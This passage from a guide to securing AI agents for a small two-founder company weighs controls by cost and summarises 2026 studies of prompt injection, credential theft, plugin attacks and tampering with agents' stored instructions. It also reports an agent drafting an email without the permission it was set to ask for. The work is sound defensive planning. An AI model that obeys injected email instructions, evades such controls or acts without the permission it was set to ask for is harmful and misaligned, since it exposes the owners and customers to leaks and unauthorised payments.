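- Cost in the first year: 6 hours × $60 + $120 = $480
- Cost in later years: 2 hours × $60 + $120 = $240

The backup is clearly worth buying at these odds. If the chance of a deletion were ten times lower, at 1%, the backup would save only $180 a year on average. That is less than it costs even in later years, so they would not buy it if they went by averages alone. The break-even chance is about 1.3% a year.

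A few years without an accident wouldn't tell Maya and Tom which side of 1.3% they are on.

The size of the worst case settles the question. If the old export turned out to be useless, the company might lose most of its customers, who bring in $144,000 a year. A 1% annual chance of losing $144,000 averages $1,440 a year, but the founders would lose nothing in most years and then lose the company, with no later years in which to earn the money back.

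They therefore adopt a separate rule for any threat that could cost more than the $30,000 they have in the bank. However unlikely the threat is, they buy the cheapest control that brings the worst case below that amount, so they buy the backup at either probability. They use averages to choose among the remaining controls. Because some disaster is always conceivable, they limit the work on each threat to a week. If that wouldn't be enough, they insure against the loss, drop the feature or accept the risk in writing.

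### Controls in order of protection per hour

The founders estimate how much each control would cut their expected yearly loss, then divide that reduction by the hours the control takes in the first year. For each row, they count only the loss that remains after the controls above it are in place.

| Control | Setup | Running cost per year | Cut in expected yearly loss | Cut per hour | Harm it leaves |
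|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested backup in a separate account | 4 hours | 2 hours and $120 | $1,800 | $300 | An outage and a day's changes |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | 4 hours | 1 hour | $1,020 | $204 | Misuse within the scope |
| Hard spending cap | 1 hour | None | $175 | $175 | Up to $150 a month, and agents that stop when they reach it |
| Separate accounts and machines | 6 hours | 2 hours and $60 | $900 | $113 | Misuse of the agent's own accounts |
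| Reading split from acting | 8 hours | 4 hours, plus extra model calls | $500 | $42 | False information passed between the agents |
| Review of plans for the live system | None | 2 hours | $40 | $20 | Dangers the plan doesn't show |

The top three are close enough that small changes would reorder them. The spending cap takes only an hour to set up, so they do it on the first evening.

If an hour is worth $60, splitting reading from acting doesn't pay for itself until the second year, and reviewing plans never does on these figures. Maya still spends ten minutes reviewing each of the dozen or so plans a year that touch the live system, because the founders may have missed a threat and she might notice something that no rule covers.

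**Code and cloud.** For the code host, Maya follows codeshrew's settings and uses a token that covers only selected repositories. She leaves the public help pages out of the selection. The token can change code and pull requests but only read issues, and it expires within 60 days. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a forgotten token, but it won't help in the first hours after a theft. The agent's new cloud key works only in a test environment with invented customers, and Maya deploys to the live site herself.

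**Refunds.** *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which to limit an agent, including the tools it can see, the recipient and amount in each request, and how much data comes back. The payment service in this example can't limit amounts, so Tom writes a small program that holds the payment key and rejects any refund above $40 and any beyond the fifth in a day.

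A hijacked assistant could then give away $200 a day until Tom noticed. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that such limits don't check whether the user asked for a payment. With a $500 limit, an agent told to pay $100 could still pay $499.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared permissions set once per department with permissions chosen for each task. The study used 600 written tasks for an invented company and weighted 15 permissions by risk. Compared with granting every permission, department limits reduced risk-weighted exposure by 27.9%. Adding a small model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%, but 23% of the test tasks then lost a permission they needed.

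The data were synthetic and the author works alone, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the trade-off probably will. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends limiting permissions to the current task. Maya does this by hand. When the agent needs more access for an unusual job, she creates a second key that expires the same day. This works while she is at her desk, but an overnight job that lacks a permission will fail.

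### What isolation has achieved in tests

The founders separate accounts and machines in three ways. They give the assistant its own mailbox, which receives support email but no password resets. They move the coding agent into a container. Maya now manages the live system only from an old laptop with no agent on it.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of isolation on OpenClaw and three similar agents. The researchers ran each agent in a virtual machine, mostly with its recommended settings, and monitored the operating system to see whether an attack reached its goal within three tries. An attack that collected stored credentials worked on OpenClaw, which had no sandbox by default, and failed on the other three, which had one.

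None of the four stopped an attacker from sending messages to strangers through the agent or reading another user's data. Similarly, a separate Mac mini didn't protect Summer Yue's inbox. Most of the attacks on one agent also worked when the researchers switched to other models.

A larger test found much less benefit from isolation. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 attack tasks on three agent platforms with five models. They planted marked credentials in the agent's workspace and used software to check whether the credentials leaked, whether hostile instructions survived a restart, and whether the agent departed from the user's request.

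| Platform | Added protection | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None | 53.5% |
| NemoClaw | Separate user accounts for the gateway and the tools | 51.7% |
| SeClaw | Container, audits, input and output checks, fewer features | 34.9% |

NemoClaw's sandbox blocked the credential theft in Pirch and colleagues' test, where the credentials were outside the agent's reach. It gained only 1.8 percentage points in this test, where the credentials were in the agent's workspace. Isolation protects what the owner leaves outside the container, so Maya has to keep live keys out of it.

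Much of SeClaw's advantage came from not having certain features. Attacks through malicious plugins bundled with skills always worked on the other two platforms and never on SeClaw, which doesn't load such plugins. The model also made a large difference. With GPT-5.4, SeClaw cut the attack success rate from 69.7% to 21.9%, but with Claude Opus 4.6 the rate was between 20% and 22% on all three platforms. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks through hostile documents succeeded more often on SeClaw than on OpenClaw. The models date from early 2026, so these rates may be too high for current models.

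Containers for coding agents usually leave the public internet open. *Threat Model*, a page about jailoc, the Czech company Seznam's container tool, explains that an agent in the container sees only the folders its owner shares and can't reach internal networks, but can reach public sites because it needs them to work. A malicious package in Maya's container could therefore send out the code and the test key.

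The assistant's saved instructions need protection too. In live OpenClaw tests with four models, *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) found that tampering with one kind of stored agent data raised average attack success from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. Locking the files blocked 97% of malicious changes but also prevented legitimate updates. Tom locks them anyway and edits them himself once a month, so the assistant can't learn a customer's preferences between edits.

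### Two agents for the mailbox

Tom also uses one agent to read email and another to act on it. The reading agent passes on only the sender's customer number, a category and the disputed charge. The acting agent can look up only that customer and reply only to the address on file. These limits also make it harder to send one customer's details to another.

Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested a similar split in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. They took 649 hostile emails that had each made a single agent running GPT-5 mini send an unauthorised message, and tried them on other arrangements.

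| Arrangement | Attacks that worked, out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent that first writes a structured summary | 92 |
| Separate reading and acting agents | 2 |
| Separate agents with a structured summary | 0 |

The split did well even when the summary had no fixed format. But the attackers had written these emails to fool a single agent. Cheng and Tsao, of the security company Trend Micro, didn't test emails designed to survive the handover, and still found injected content in 63.7% of the structured summaries. The founders therefore assume that the split removes three-quarters of the risk from hostile email, far less than the test suggests.

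Tom must approve any refund above $40. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) argues for fixed, tested procedures instead of plans that an agent improvises. In its example, a model spots an email recommending a place to stay, and the mail program shows a booking button. If a hostile email fools the model, the worst result is an unwanted booking button. The paper presents no measurements, but the idea suits these larger refunds. Tom sees a refund button beside the customer's message, and no money moves until he clicks it.

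*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter protection called GAAP, which tracks each private item and asks the user before the agent sends it to a new recipient. In tests of seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, GAAP prevented every data leak, while each attack worked against an unprotected agent on at least some tasks. In tests without attacks, GAAP completed up to 10% fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Model costs were 2.9 times as high, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28.

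GAAP also asked the user 1.5 questions per task. If the assistant handles 20 emails a day, Tom would have to answer about 30 questions, although the number should fall as the system remembers his decisions. He might soon approve requests without reading them. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so it wouldn't prevent a deletion or a wrong refund. The founders decide not to use GAAP.

### Every's agent in comparison

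The company Every protects its agent Claudie with four layers of defence, listed here from most to least reliable: limits on what the agent can access, code that blocks some actions, written rules for the agent, and logs. Maya and Tom also rely mostly on limited access and code. The main difference is that Every's script stops Claudie from sending any email, while Tom only restricts who the support assistant can email, because it has to answer customers.

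Every also suggests refusing any package release less than seven days old, a rule worth copying. For stronger protection, it recommends keeping credentials in a separate service that the agent can call but can't read, as Tom's refund program does. An attacker who controls the agent can still make permitted requests but can't steal the credentials to use elsewhere.

Claudie serves more people than Tom's assistant, so Every needs rules about who may ask for what. Administrators' requests run in bypass mode, and other colleagues get fewer tools. Every admits that a colleague who continues an administrator's conversation may inherit the administrator's permissions. It also admits that only written rules stop non-administrators from getting Claudie to post or send things through its browser. Maya and Tom are both administrators, so neither gap matters to them until they hire someone.

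Every's scoring method seems too generous because it counts a scenario as a "non-threat" if at least one control in code catches it. Every's email script checks for particular commands, so an agent with a logged-in browser might still send the same message through a website. The two founders therefore count a threat as covered only after trying to get around the control.

### Whether they did a good enough job

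Settings don't always do what their labels promise. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), researchers set Claude to ask before creating an email draft, and it created one without asking. They got the same result in a fresh session. Maya and Tom therefore spend two hours testing their own controls:

- Maya creates a throwaway database in the live account and tries to delete it with the agent's cloud key.
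- Tom asks the assistant for a $41 refund, then for six small ones in a day.
- He emails the support address from a private account, asking the assistant to forward another customer's message.
- They set the spending cap to $2, use it up and check that the provider refuses the next request.
- Maya restores the backup and checks that it contains all 300 customers.

They estimate that their expected yearly loss has fallen from $5,280 to $845. They write down the risks they accept: an occasional wrong refund, a misdirected reply, and up to a day of lost changes after a deletion.

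The tampered package accounts for $500 of the remaining $845 and could still end the company. An intruder on Maya's laptop might add malicious code to the product, and she would then deploy it herself. No control they can set up in a week removes that risk, so they ask an insurer for a quote and record that they accept the risk until they receive it.

They will review the plan every six months, and sooner if any of these things happens:

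- An agent gets a new credential, a wider scope or a new source of outside text.
- They change the model or the agent software, because the same protection can work differently with another model.
- Someone joins or leaves the company.
- The number of customers doubles, or the bank balance falls well below $30,000.
- A supplier reports a breach, or one of their controls stops something serious.

### The first hour after a suspected compromise

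Suppose Tom finds a dozen emails in the assistant's sent folder that neither founder recognises. The founders have already agreed which steps to take and in what order, based largely on what went wrong in the reported cases. They keep the list on paper, with the web address of every page where they can revoke a credential.

1. **3:00 to 3:05.** Tom stops the assistant's server from the hosting company's control panel, and Maya disconnects her laptop from the network. They don't delete or wipe anything, because they will need the files to find out what happened. They talk by phone, since an intruder may be reading their email.
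2. **3:05 to 3:20.** Working from the old laptop, they revoke every credential either agent could use, starting with those that could do the most lasting damage. They begin with the cloud and payment keys, then end all mailbox sessions and change the password, and then revoke the code host token. The model key comes last because its cap limits the loss to $150. They try each old credential to make sure it no longer works.
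3. **3:20 to 3:35.** They look for ways the intruder could return, such as new users, login keys, mail-forwarding rules and scheduled jobs. They also check the separate backup and pause the automatic deletion of old copies, so that damaged data can't replace the last good copy.
4. **3:35 to 3:50.** They download the suppliers' logs and list the emails sent, refunds issued and customer records read, with times.
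5. **3:50 to 4:00.** They decide whom to tell first. They also note when they became aware of the problem, because the GDPR's 72-hour deadline may run from that moment.

New keys wait until the founders have a clean machine to put them on, even if the site stays down overnight.

If an agent has deleted data and nothing suggests an intruder, Maya and Tom follow a different order. They stop the agent and don't let it attempt a repair. Maya contacts the cloud provider at once, because it may still hold a copy that she can't see. Meanwhile, Tom restores the backup into a new database and leaves the damaged one untouched, in case it still contains that day's changes.
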